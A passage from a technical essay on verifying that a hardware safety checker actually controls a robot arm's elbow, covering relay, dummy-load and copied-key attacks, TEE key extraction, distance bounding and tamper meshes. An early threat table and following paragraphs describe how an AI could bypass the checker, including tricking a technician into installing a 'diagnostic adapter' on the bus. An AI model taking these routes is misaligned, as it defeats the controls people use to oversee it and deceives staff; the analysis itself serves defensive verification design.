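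This works for parts that contain a processor and a key, but a copper wire or an ordinary motor has neither. The checker can describe them only indirectly, by copying an entry from its configuration file or by measuring a property such as the resistance of the motor's windings. Another motor of the same model would give nearly the same measurement.

The layout also includes only parts that identify themselves. A laptop on the bus can stay silent until it sends the drive a command, and until then the lead attester's evidence is the same as if the laptop weren't there. So even signed reports from every known part can't rule out an unknown one.

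### Who could bypass the checker?

| Attacker | Extra command source | Replaced drive or motor | Direct power | Force on a blocking part | False inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confined to software | Through a device already on the bus | Only by altering the drive's software | No | No | Through software that handles sensor data |
| AI with robots or human helpers | Yes | With enough time at the machine | With enough time at the machine | Yes | Yes |
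| Technician | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI confined to software can't attach a new device to the bus, so it has to work through one that is already there. According to Serag and colleagues, a remote attacker who controls such a device in a car can read messages and inject false ones. On many ordinary units, software alone can take over the lower-level circuits that enforce the bus's rules. The diagnostic protocol in many cars also allows a unit's firmware to be changed over the bus, though manufacturers can require authentication. In the arm, the AI controller has its own cable to the checker and no connection to the bus, which removes the easiest route. A networked gripper or maintenance gateway on the bus could restore that route.

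However, software can't move cables. If an inspector has confirmed the wiring and every programmable device on the bus attests to its software, the verifier has fairly good evidence that this attacker hasn't bypassed the checker. The wiring doesn't need another inspection until somebody could have changed it.

The AI can make physical changes to the hardware through robots or human helpers. Serag and colleagues distinguish brief access, which is enough to attach a device to a bus, from the extensive access needed to disconnect units or rearrange the wiring, which is often limited to authorised people. A helper with a few minutes at an open cabinet could therefore add a device that sends commands, while replacing the drive would take longer. An AI that can issue maintenance orders could ask for a "diagnostic adapter" on the bus, and a technician might install it as a routine job without knowing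 its real purpose.

Technicians have tools, spare parts and permission to open the cabinet, so they can carry out every bypass in the table. They can also cause some by accident, such as a wrong gear ratio. A dishonest technician still has to hide the change from colleagues and from whoever services the arm next.

The owner controls the building, the maintenance records and the technicians' instructions, and can spend weeks tampering with the device. The owner can remove a bypass before an announced inspection and put it back afterwards. The owner can also take the checker out of the device and have it respond to the regulator's requests from a workbench, which is called a cuckoo attack.

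## How can a genuine checker attest while sitting outside the control path?

In a cuckoo attack, the verifier receives genuine evidence from the wrong machine. Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* named the attack and analysed it for ordinary PCs. Most of the analysis carries over to a robot arm. But a PC's user can usually vouch for the machine, while a regulator can't count on an arm's owner to do so. The regulator also needs to know what the arm's security chip controls, whereas a PC's user usually only needs to know which chip is inside the machine.

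### A computer both trusted and untrusted

In this scenario, Alice wants to read her email on a PC that may contain malware. The PC has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip that stores hashes of the software the PC loads and signs them on request, much as the elbow's checker does. Alice carries a small trusted device, such as a USB fob, that sends a nonce and checks the signed reply. She has protected the PC from physical tampering. But she doesn't know her TPM's public key, and the chip maker's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM.

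An attacker has put malware on Alice's PC and owns a second PC with its own TPM. The malware forwards Alice's nonce to the second PC, which runs approved software, and passes back the signed answer. The signature, certificate, hashes and nonce are all correct, so the fob accepts Alice's PC and she types her password into the malware. Encrypting her secrets with the key she has just received wouldn't protect them, because the key belongs to the attacker's TPM. A TPM resists only software attacks, and the attacker can take this one apart to extract the key.

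Parno described the situation in predicate logic, with six axioms about people (*p*), computers (*c*) and chips (*t*). The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ SaysSecure(*p*, *c*) → PhysSecure(*c*) | If a trusted person vouches for a computer's hardware, the computer is physically secure |
| 2 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(*c*) → ¬TrustedT(*t*) | A chip in a physically insecure computer is not trustworthy |
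| 3 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ PhysSecure(*c*) → TrustedT(*t*) | A chip in a physically secure computer is trustworthy |
| 4 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ TrustedT(*t*) → TrustedC(*c*) | A computer with a trustworthy chip is trustworthy, because the chip can attest to its software |
| 5 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬TrustedT(*t*) → ¬TrustedC(*c*) | A computer with an untrustworthy chip is not trustworthy |
| 6 | CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*) | If a computer reports that it contains a chip, it does |

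Five assumptions describe the attack. C is Alice's PC, M is the attacker's PC, and T is the chip in M.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(Alice) | Assumption: Alice trusts herself |
| 2 | SaysSecure(Alice, C) | Assumption: she vouches for her own PC |
| 3 | PhysSecure(C) | Axiom 1, from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | CompSaysOn(C, T) | Assumption: malware makes C report that it contains T |
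| 5 | On(T, C) | Axiom 6, from step 4 |
| 6 | TrustedT(T) | Axiom 3, from steps 3 and 5 |
| 7 | TrustedC(C) | Axiom 4, from steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | On(T, M) | Assumption: T is really in the attacker's PC |
| 9 | ¬PhysSecure(M) | Assumption: the attacker can open M |
| 10 | ¬TrustedT(T) | Axiom 2, from steps 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ¬TrustedC(C) | Axiom 5, from steps 5 and 10 |
| 12 | Contradiction | Steps 7 and 11 |

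The steps imply that Alice's PC is both trusted and untrusted. The error is in step 5, which places T in Alice's PC when it is in the attacker's. That step depends on axiom 6, which assumes that a computer correctly reports which chip it contains. Dropping the assumption in step 4 would also remove the contradiction, but that would mean assuming the PC has no malware, which is what Alice is trying to find out.

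Parno therefore proposed two replacements for axiom 6:

HwSaysOn(*t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ PersonSaysOn(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

The hardware version needs a direct connection to the chip, such as a special port that malware can't intercept. In the other version, a person Alice trusts tells her which chip is in the machine. For example, the manufacturer could print a hash of the chip's public key on the case. Parno considered the special port the most secure option but doubted that manufacturers would adopt it, and preferred the printed hash among the options that seemed practical. However, an attacker could stick a different label over the one on a public kiosk, and the owner of a robot arm could do the same.

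### From "on" to "controls"

A regulator needs a different relation in place of On(*t*, *c*). Let Controls(*k*, *a*) mean that checker *k* has exclusive control of actuator *a*. Two of the axioms then become:

4′. Controls(*k*, *a*) ∧ TrustedK(*k*) → SafeA(*a*)

6′. ReportFrom(*a*, *k*) → Controls(*k*, *a*)

TrustedK(*k*) means that the checker is genuine and unaltered, and SafeA(*a*) means that the actuator obeys the rule (leaving aside false sensor readings). ReportFrom(*a*, *k*) means that the machine containing *a* returns a valid report signed by *k*. A regulator who treats a passing report as evidence that the elbow is safe is relying on axiom 6′, which is implausible when stated explicitly.

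Suppose the owner moves the elbow's checker to a workbench, forwards the regulator's requests to it, and commands the drive from a laptop. The report is valid, so axiom 6′ gives Controls(*k*, elbow). Because the checker is genuine, axiom 4′ gives SafeA(elbow), even though the laptop can swing the elbow to 110 degrees.

This is worse than Alice's situation. Her contradiction depends on the attacker being able to break into chip T, which is how T becomes untrustworthy in step 10. The arm's owner doesn't have to break into anything. The conclusion about the elbow is false even if the checker is completely trustworthy, so a more tamper-resistant chip would not correct it.

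Knowing the chip's location also helps less with the arm than with the PC. Once Alice knows the right chip is in her PC, she can rely on the PC's wiring because she has protected the machine from tampering. The regulator can't rely on the arm's wiring, so even a perfect repair of axiom 6 would let the regulator derive only On(*k*, arm), not Controls(*k*, elbow).

The largest difference concerns axiom 1. Alice can vouch for her PC because she looks after it and has no reason to deceive herself. The arm's owner looks after it but may be the attacker, so the regulator has to allow for ¬PhysSecure(arm). If the checker's chip resists only software attacks, the regulator must then treat the chip as untrustworthy by axiom 2 and the arm as untrustworthy by axiom 5, even if the owner has never tampered with either. To trust the arm, the regulator needs an independent person to vouch for it, or hardware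 that resists physical attack well enough for axiom 2 not to apply.

### Relay, dummy load and copied key

An owner can produce a valid report for an arm whose checker no longer controls the elbow in at least three ways.

In the *relay* form, a genuine checker elsewhere answers for the arm. If the regulator accepts any genuine checker, one device in the owner's office could answer for twenty arms. If the regulator has a record of each arm's public key, the owner has to use that arm's own checker but can still move it to the workbench.

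In the *dummy-load* form, the genuine checker stays in the arm and controls a detached or spare motor, while another circuit moves the elbow. Everything in the checker's report is true, including any log of commands and sensor readings, but the log describes the wrong motor. Detecting this requires a physical test of the elbow.

In the *copied-key* form, the owner extracts the attestation key from a genuine chip and gives it to ordinary software. For each new nonce, the software signs the hashes that the regulator expects, so no genuine checker needs to be running anywhere.

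| | Relay | Dummy load | Copied key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the genuine checker | Outside the arm | Inside the arm | Anywhere, or destroyed |
| What signs the report | The genuine checker | The genuine checker | Software with the stolen key |
| Effect of cutting the network | No valid answer | None | None |
| Effect of recording each arm's public key | The owner must use that arm's checker | None | The owner must extract that arm's key |

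Parno considered cutting off the network to defend Alice's PC. Alice could unplug the cable, or her fob could jam the wireless connection. This stops a relay, because malware on the PC can't reach the attacker's chip. But if the attacker has extracted that chip's key and stored it on the PC beforehand, along with the chip's certificate and a list of approved hashes, the malware can imitate the chip without a connection. We could have expected this from the logical model, because none of its axioms mentions a network and the contradiction requires only a source of valid answers, wherever it is.

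Cutting the network also fails to expose a dummy load, because the genuine checker is inside the arm and generates the responses there. A remote regulator can't cut the network completely anyway, because the report has to travel over it. An inspector on site could disconnect the arm from the network and query the checker through a cable, or the regulator could try to rule out a distant checker by limiting the response time.

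### What it costs to copy a key

The expense of hardware attacks, long an argument against worrying about copied keys, has fallen sharply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built equipment to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They cite an earlier estimate that such equipment would cost about $170,000.

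Chuang and colleagues attacked trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of server processors that cloud companies use to keep customers' data private. The processors encrypt these areas in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. By observing repeated values, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with all its security updates. They could then sign valid reports for software running without any protection. They also relayed an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer, presenting it as if it came from their own.

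Related attacks were similarly cheap. WireTap worked on older Intel servers, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that it extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM bypasses memory encryption with about $50 of custom hardware, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026). It requires access to the server's motherboard, but KU Leuven (2025), where some of the research took place, warned that it leaves no trace. A later inspection might therefore find nothing wrong.

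Some attacks don't require physical access. AMD's server processors derive a different signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret built into the chip. Hashing is one-way, so someone who compromises old firmware shouldn't be able to calculate the key for a newer version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the original secret from the first generation of processors with this design. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including those that fix known flaws. The attack requires full control of the server's software and firmware, which the server's owner has.

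AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for the physical attacks because they are outside the product's scope. Intel also calls them out of scope in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

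These prices don't apply directly to the elbow, because its checker could be a microcontroller with its key, program and working memory on one chip, which leaves no external memory traffic to observe. The results are more useful for judging how far to trust such estimates, since one attack turned out to cost less than a hundredth of the published figure. A regulator who relies on a key being too expensive to extract should probably expect to revise that judgement during the arm's service life.

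*Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit private software, concludes that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the attesting machine. It recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider with guarded data centres. That works for software, which can run anywhere, but the elbow's checker has to approve a command every 10 milliseconds, so it belongs next to the drive, in the owner's building.

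### Binding evidence to one machine

Several recent defences are meant to tie a report to a particular machine or place. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents *Data Center Execution Assurance* (DCEA), a design for cloud customers that combines evidence from a server's processor with evidence from its TPM. In what Rezabek and colleagues call a "mix-and-match" attack, a dishonest operator runs a customer's program on its own premises, where it can attack the hardware, and forwards only the TPM requests to an honest machine in a data centre. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but they come from different machines.

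DCEA prevents it in four steps:

1. As the server starts, it records hashes of its firmware and operating software in the TPM.
2. A virtual TPM, which is a software version serving the customer's program, creates a signing key that works only while the recorded hashes have their approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The customer's program puts a hash of the matching public key into its own report, which the processor signs.
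4. The verifier checks both sets of signatures, the nonces and the hash of the public key, and confirms that the software measurements agree.

If the operator forwards the TPM requests to another machine, the response arrives under a different key and the hash doesn't match. Comparing software measurements alone wouldn't detect this, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. A certificate from the data centre's operator identifies the physical TPM and therefore the machine. Rezabek and colleagues proved that if the verifier accepts the combined evidence, both halves came from one physical platform. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, which they justify by arguing that a cloud provider would lose more from a scandal than it would gain from an attack.

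In the arm, the equivalent would be a checker whose processor and security chip attest to each other. A checker connected to a dummy load would still pass, because both chips are genuine, sit on the same board inside the arm, and started with approved software. DCEA looks for inconsistencies between the two, and a dummy load doesn't create any.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could extend the approach to equipment on customers' premises by adding tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusion. An enclosure that also covered the drive and the motor cables might expose a dummy load, but the binding between the chips would add little to that protection.

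### Endorsement by an organisation

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simpler way to show who manages a machine. The organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier first checks the processor's attestation report in the usual way, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. In tests on Intel processors, this added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke a certificate, for example when it sells a machine, without waiting for the chip maker.

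This stops a relay from a machine that the organisation hasn't endorsed. It also limits the damage from a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the identifier of the chip it came from. A thief can use the key to sign any report, but the report can still be traced to the thief's own chip.

A regulator could use the method for robot arms by having an inspector sign each checker's identifier. In the logical model, the inspector would supply PersonSaysOn(*p*, *t*, *c*), with a signature that any verifier can check. If the factory signed its own certificates, the regulator would again have to trust the owner. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, but the arm's owner has that access. An owner who extracts the key from an endorsed checker has a key with the right identifier.

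This check doesn't detect the dummy load either, because the endorsed checker is still in the arm and the arm still belongs to the factory named in the certificate. Moving the checker to the workbench also leaves its identifier unchanged.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations, may be the closest model for what a regulator needs. According to Sakurai, its methods for registering a machine include visits by members to witness its location, and each addition requires a majority vote. Sakurai treats these visits as a drawback that TEE Anchor avoids. For a robot arm, they would be the most useful part, because a visitor can also see where the checker's cables go.

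### Keys that only one machine can derive

Another approach is to give two components a secret that nothing outside the machine can obtain. Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022), in *SYNERGÍA*, use a random number φ. While the computer starts, protected code generates φ and adds it to one of the TPM's registers:

new value = hash(old value ‖ φ)

A program in an enclave keeps a copy of the new value that only the same enclave on the same processor can read. Later it requests a signed report from the TPM and compares the report with its copy. Another TPM can't produce the right value without φ, so a forwarded request fails. The system also uses trusted beacons to confirm that the computer is in the right data centre, and it assumes that the hardware can't be physically attacked.

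*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a software problem that resembles the dummy load. A genuine enclave can pass attestation while a malicious program outside it supplies its inputs and misuses its results. PRA-TLS therefore also attests to the outside program. A trusted background program, the attester daemon, hashes the outside program's code and obtains a signed report on the computer's software from the TPM.

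A malicious program might forward the request to the daemon on a clean machine. To prevent this, the daemon and the main application each use an enclave signed by the same developer. The two enclaves derive the same secret key only if they run on the same processor. Each enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key, and the application's enclave compares the results. If the daemon is on another machine, the comparison fails.

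Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to prove that relayed evidence fails under their assumptions. Those assumptions include a sound operating-system kernel and daemon and exclude an attacker who physically moves the TPM to another computer. Opening a connection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds without attestation. The 1.3-second delay would be acceptable for an hourly report from the arm but not for motor commands.

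The proof also leaves out RA-TLS, the older Intel protocol that PRA-TLS builds on, because earlier work had analysed it. But *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports "diversion attacks" on RA-TLS, which Sakurai describes as redirecting a connection to a different machine that runs identical software.

PRA-TLS can cover the program around an enclave because that program runs on the same processor. In the arm, PRA-TLS could show that the right program passes requests to the elbow rule and receives its answers. The attestation chain would end at the last program before the output pins. The drive has its own processor, which would derive a different key, and the motor has no processor, so it cannot derive a key. Attestation would not detect a dummy load connected beyond the pins, because all the keys and hashes would stay the same.

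### Binding evidence to a connection

The regulator may also want to send the checker something confidential or important, such as a new rule file, and be sure it reaches the device that attested. *Attested TLS* combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) found relay attacks on every implementation that attests during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

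In one version, an impostor accepts the regulator's connection and forwards its nonce to a genuine device. The device includes the nonce in its signed evidence, and the impostor passes the evidence back. The regulator now has an encrypted connection to the impostor but evidence about the genuine device. Sardar traces the problem to protocols that tie the evidence to the other side before authenticating it. The resulting vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The security firm Trail of Bits had extensively reviewed one of the affected systems, from Meta, though without formal methods. Sardar knows of no attacks on designs that attest after the handshake.

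For the elbow, attesting after the handshake would probably keep an impostor from reading or changing the regulator's messages, but it would not stop an owner who doesn't need to do either. The arm's network port could forward the encrypted traffic, unread, to the genuine checker on the workbench. The regulator would then be connected to that checker, as the protocol requires, while the laptop controls the elbow. With a dummy load, the owner wouldn't need to reroute the traffic.

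### An endorsement for the motor

All of these defences bind a chip to something else that can hold a key or appear in a certificate: another chip, an enclave, a network connection, an organisation or a site. None binds a chip to a motor. The closest substitute is to extend PersonSaysOn to the whole actuation path. An inspector *p* could trace the cables on day *d* and sign a statement that checker *k* has exclusive control of actuator *a*:

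TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ PersonSaysControls(*p*, *k*, *a*, *d*) → Controls(*k*, *a*) on day *d*

This version of axiom 6′ is sound if the inspector is honest and thorough. To use it a month later, the regulator also needs the premise that nobody has changed the actuation path since day *d*. The checker's reports support that premise only for the checker's own software.

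## Can response times show that the checker is next to the motor?

An owner who moves the checker to a workbench can forward the regulator's challenges, but not instantly. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). *Distance bounding* uses this limit to detect relay attacks. A timer sends a challenge, measures how long the answer takes, and calculates the greatest possible distance to the device that answered:

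*d* = *c*(*T* − *p*)/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, *T* is the round-trip time and *p* is the time the device needs to process the challenge. If *T* is 30 nanoseconds and *p* is 20, the device is at most 1.5 metres away. A relay can add delay, which makes the device seem farther away, but it can't make the signal faster.

Each nanosecond of uncertainty in *T* or *p* adds 15 centimetres to the bound, which rules out timing an ordinary attestation report. In 2008 a TPM took half a second or more to sign one, and the time varied considerably between chips and even on a single chip. If a device could sign almost instantly, a response that took half a second could come from 75,000 km away. Parno therefore considered distance bounding infeasible for the TPMs of the time.

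### Single bits first, signature afterwards

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper they presented in 1993, took the slow cryptography out of the timed part. With a timer beside the robot arm, their protocol would work as follows:

1. The timer generates *n* random challenge bits, and the checker generates *n* random answer bits.
2. The timer sends its first bit, and the checker immediately returns its own first bit. The timer records the round-trip time, and they repeat this for the remaining bits.
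3. The checker signs both strings of bits, and the timer verifies the signature.

The signature doesn't need to be fast because the timer has already stopped. The signature shows that the quick answers came from the checker and not from another device nearby. It also covers the challenges, which prevents a relay from collecting the answers early. To do that, the relay would have to send the checker guessed challenges, and the checker would sign those guesses. The probability that they all match the real challenges is 2⁻ⁿ for n challenge bits, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

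The exchange uses single bits because a device can answer one bit with a few logic gates, which keeps *p* short and steady. A packet passes through layers of hardware and software that detect symbols, correct errors and resend lost data, which makes its arrival time less precise. Hancke and Kuhn (2005) argue in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* that responses must therefore be timed in the physical layer, where individual bits arrive.

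A dishonest checker could send its answer bits before the challenges arrived and so appear closer. Brands and Chaum's second version prevents this. The checker first commits to a secret string by sending the string's hash, and each answer then depends on both a bit of that string and the challenge bit.

Hancke and Kuhn designed a version for cheap radio tags that needs no signature at the end. The tag and its reader share a key *K*. The reader sends a nonce, and both sides use it with *K* to calculate two rows of bits before the timing starts. Each challenge bit then selects the row that supplies the next answer, and the tag discards the bit in the other row:

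| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A relay can again send the tag a guessed challenge early. Half the time the guess is right and the relay gets the correct answer. Otherwise the tag has discarded the bit the relay needs, so the relay has to guess the answer, which is right half the time. The relay therefore succeeds with probability 3/4 in each round and (3/4)ⁿ over n rounds, so this version needs more than twice as many rounds as Brands and Chaum's for the same security.

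*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) still describes distance bounding as critical for detecting relay attacks, which threaten contactless payments, wireless car keys and access cards.

### A six-metre limit for payment cards

Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, showed how much time ordinary systems leave for a relay attack. They replaced the electronics in a second-hand payment terminal and wired a counterfeit card to a laptop. When a cardholder put a genuine card into the altered terminal, the counterfeit card could use it to pay at a real terminal elsewhere. The attack worked on a live terminal in Britain's Chip & PIN system, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. When Drimer and Murdoch added three seconds of delay, a handheld card reader still completed its transactions. That is enough time for a signal to reach a card 450,000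 km away and return.

A stricter time limit on the existing messages wouldn't help much. One of the card's calculations can take around 100 milliseconds, so an attacker who runs the card's clock 1% fast gains a millisecond, which is enough time for a signal travelling at the speed of light to reach a card 150 km away and return.

Drimer and Murdoch adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to wires. In their prototype, one programmable chip acted as both card and terminal, and a cable of 0.3, 1 or 2 metres connected the two halves. The terminal's clock ticked every 5 nanoseconds. With the 0.3-metre cable, the terminal received the correct bit if it read the line after 20 nanoseconds but not after 15. Errors were so rare that a terminal could reject any run with one wrong bit, and a relay that guessed would pass all 64 rounds about once in 100 million attempts. Drimer and Murdoch calculated that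 an attacker with perfect equipment would have to be within about 6 metres.

The added circuit used only 93 look-up tables and 37 single-bit memory cells for both halves together, so a checker could presumably include something similar. A six-metre limit would rule out a checker on a workbench in another building, but not one on a workbench beside the arm.

### Timing security chips and enclaves

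Most existing chips lack such a circuit, so other researchers have tried to get useful bounds from slower operations. In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) considered an attacker who hides a public kiosk elsewhere and replaces it with an impostor that forwards challenges to it. To detect this, the user's smart card requests a long series of signed reports and compares the total time with earlier measurements of an honest kiosk.

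In the experiments, 200 requests to a TPM took about 149 seconds. The total varied so little within the largest group of runs that a relay could add only 0.82 milliseconds before crossing the 95% threshold. Fink and colleagues calculated that the relay would need a 14.8-gigabit connection to move its messages in that time, which in practice meant a visible cable. That margin is about 4 microseconds per request, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel 600 metres and back.

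That is a huge improvement on 75,000 km, but the experiments don't show that the method is reliable, because the TPM and the smart card were timed separately and the complete protocol was never run. Some honest TPM runs took 4 milliseconds longer than the main group, and some smart-card runs took 0.6 seconds longer, so both would have triggered alarms. Fink and colleagues say false alarms are likely but didn't measure how often they occur. Nine years later, *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) still described signing times as too variable for distance bounding. *simTPM* (2019), a design for a TPM on a phone's SIM card, considered a limit of 721 microseconds, which would allow a device that answered instantly to be 108 km away.

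Enclaves are easier to time because they run ordinary programs and can give quick, simple answers. In *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018), a small trusted device plugs into a server's USB port. It attests the enclave, sets up an encrypted connection and then runs 50 rounds. In each round, it sends a random number *r* and the enclave must reply *r* + 1. The enclave passes if at least 15 correct replies each arrive within 186 microseconds.

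Puddu's doctoral thesis describes the tests, which covered 20 million rounds. Honest answers took 185 microseconds on average and relayed ones took 264. The simulation favoured the attacker by placing the second computer only a metre away, calculating answers in advance, and halving network delays to represent faster equipment. Puddu calculated from these measurements that a relay would pass with probability 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴, while an honest enclave would fail about once in 43 million attempts. The device keeps checking after the first test and ends the connection soon after somebody unplugs it. The estimated chance of a false disconnection in ten years is 0.016%.

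These probabilities apply to relays that use ordinary network equipment. The simulated relay was slow because of its network hardware. Light takes only 7 nanoseconds to cross a metre and return, so in 186 microseconds it could in principle cover 28 km and return. Puddu excludes attackers with physical access to the server, but the arm's owner could build a faster link. Puddu also points out that a copied attestation key would defeat any proximity test.

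### A challenge that only a camera can receive

Another way to detect a relay is to make it do something slow. *Presence Attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for a phone user to check whether the protected software answering her laptop is on the phone in her hand. The laptop displays a random picture, and the protected software reads it directly from the phone's camera, authenticates it and sends it back. If the software is on another phone, malware has to show the picture again on a second screen in front of that phone's camera.

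The second screen adds at least 16 milliseconds, the time it takes to draw one image. The slowest honest answer should therefore take 82 milliseconds and the fastest relayed answer 98. In 50 honest runs on a small development board with a webcam, the slowest answer took 81.7 milliseconds, while the fastest simulated relay took 110. The gap was wider in a second version, in which both devices have a screen and a camera. Honest answers took at most 156.3 milliseconds and relayed ones at least 220.3. Zhang and colleagues observed no errors in either version, but 50 runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

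The scheme assumes that nobody has modified the phone's hardware, and it fails if the attacker has a well-placed camera in the same room, connected directly to the other phone. Most importantly for the elbow, it needs an honest person at the machine to set up the screen and compare the pictures. A regulator who had such a person could also ask them to inspect the cables.

### Locating AI chips by network delay

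A bound of hundreds of kilometres is good enough for some purposes. A government that restricts exports of AI chips might want to know which country a chip is in. A server at a known location could challenge the chip over the internet and time its signed answer. A round trip of 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 km of the server, and timing answers to servers in several cities would narrow its location to where the circles overlap.

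This method can't be very precise. Puddu notes that even highly optimised connections between major data centres in the same region take a millisecond or more, which corresponds to 150 km. Congestion or an indirect route makes the chip seem farther away, so a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled. A fast answer is better evidence that the chip is nearby, if nobody has copied its key.

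The same method can't show that the elbow's checker is next to its motor. Moving the checker to a workbench 20 metres away adds only 0.13 microseconds to the round trip, and normal variation in an internet connection would hide this delay.

### Why position alone can't identify a device

Several timers can't replace a secret key. Suppose one verifier is west of the arm and another is east of it. They send messages *x* and *y*, timed to reach the arm at the same moment. A device there is supposed to combine the two messages and immediately send the result to both verifiers.

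Two attackers can imitate this device without being at the arm, if one stands on each side of it. The western attacker intercepts *x*, keeps a copy and sends another east. The eastern attacker intercepts *y*, keeps a copy and sends another west. The copy of *x* reaches the eastern attacker exactly when the honest device's answer would have passed on its way east. With both messages, the eastern attacker can calculate the answer and send it to the eastern verifier on time. The western attacker answers the western verifier in the same way.

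In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved that secure positioning is impossible in the standard model. The result assumes that colluding attackers control all the space that honest parties don't occupy (*Position Based Quantum Cryptography*, ERCIM News). Chandran and colleagues also showed that secure positioning is possible if attackers can retrieve only a limited part of the information sent to them.

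The attack works because the two attackers know everything an honest device at the arm would know. They no longer do if the checker holds a key, *K*, that nobody can extract. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, an attacker beside the timer can't calculate the two rows of bits without *K*, and asking a distant checker for each answer takes too long. A pass therefore shows that the chip holding *K* is within distance *d* of the timer, which is a narrower claim than the one Chandran and colleagues proved impossible to verify.

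Hancke and Kuhn assume that the tag doesn't help an accomplice who is closer to the reader. The arm's owner would willingly act as that accomplice, but a checker running reviewed software won't release its answers in advance. If the owner extracts the key, however, ordinary software beside the timer can answer every challenge in time, so the bound is only as trustworthy as the chip's resistance to physical attack.

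### A timer beside the motor

The timer has to be within a few metres of the motor, on the owner's premises, to tell whether the checker is in the arm or on a nearby workbench. The regulator receives a signed statement from the timer rather than measuring the response times itself. Hancke and Kuhn say their protocol can't prove a distance to anyone who doesn't trust the party doing the timing. Drimer and Murdoch raise the same problem for payments, where a customer who disputes a transaction has to trust the merchant's terminal.

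The owner could carry the timer and the checker to the workbench together, and the checker would still pass. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* makes a similar objection to plugging a trusted device into an untrusted computer, since the method works only if the device stays intact. The paper also notes that proximity doesn't identify a device when several are in range, as in a factory full of arms, so the timer must have the right checker's key. An inspector could record that key and bolt the timer to the arm, but the regulator would then need evidence that nobody had unbolted it.

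The drive could time the responses, since the motor needs a drive to move. An ordinary machine bus is too slow for this. A bit on a classic CAN bus lasts at least a microsecond, and a microsecond of uncertainty in the response time leaves the checker's distance uncertain by 150 metres. The drive and the checker would need a dedicated connection with a fast circuit like Drimer and Murdoch's.

Even if the timer is fixed to the elbow, nobody can copy the key, and the distance bound is 15 centimetres, the owner can still connect the checker to a dummy load. The checker will pass every round, because the timed signals travel only between it and the timer. If the drive is the timer, the owner can leave the timing connection in place and add a laptop as a second source of commands.

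Distance bounding can therefore expose a relay but not a dummy load. A checker can be close to the motor even if commands can reach the motor without passing through it. Evidence that the checker is in the only path to the motor has to come from the connections themselves, for example from the reflections of electrical pulses sent along the cables.

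## Can the enclosure and wiring report tampering?

To bypass the checker, somebody has to change the machine physically, for example by plugging a laptop into the bus or connecting a second drive to the motor. A tamper sensor can detect this by measuring the enclosure or the cables and comparing the result with a reference measurement taken when the regulator trusted the machine. If the two differ by too much, the device erases its attestation key and can't sign another report. How useful this is for the elbow depends on how much of the joint fits inside the protected region and how much an untampered joint changes in normal use.

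### Conductive meshes and zeroization

Most practical experience with detecting tampering comes from hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant computers that banks and cloud companies use to store cryptographic keys. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes IBM's 4765 module. A plastic film with fine conductive tracks wraps the whole circuit board, and tough, opaque resin covers the film. The tracks zigzag across four layers, and neighbouring tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. A circuit inside measures the tracks continuously. If a drill cuts one, the circuit erases the secret keys (zeroization). The keys are in memory that needs constant power, so erasing them is almost instant.

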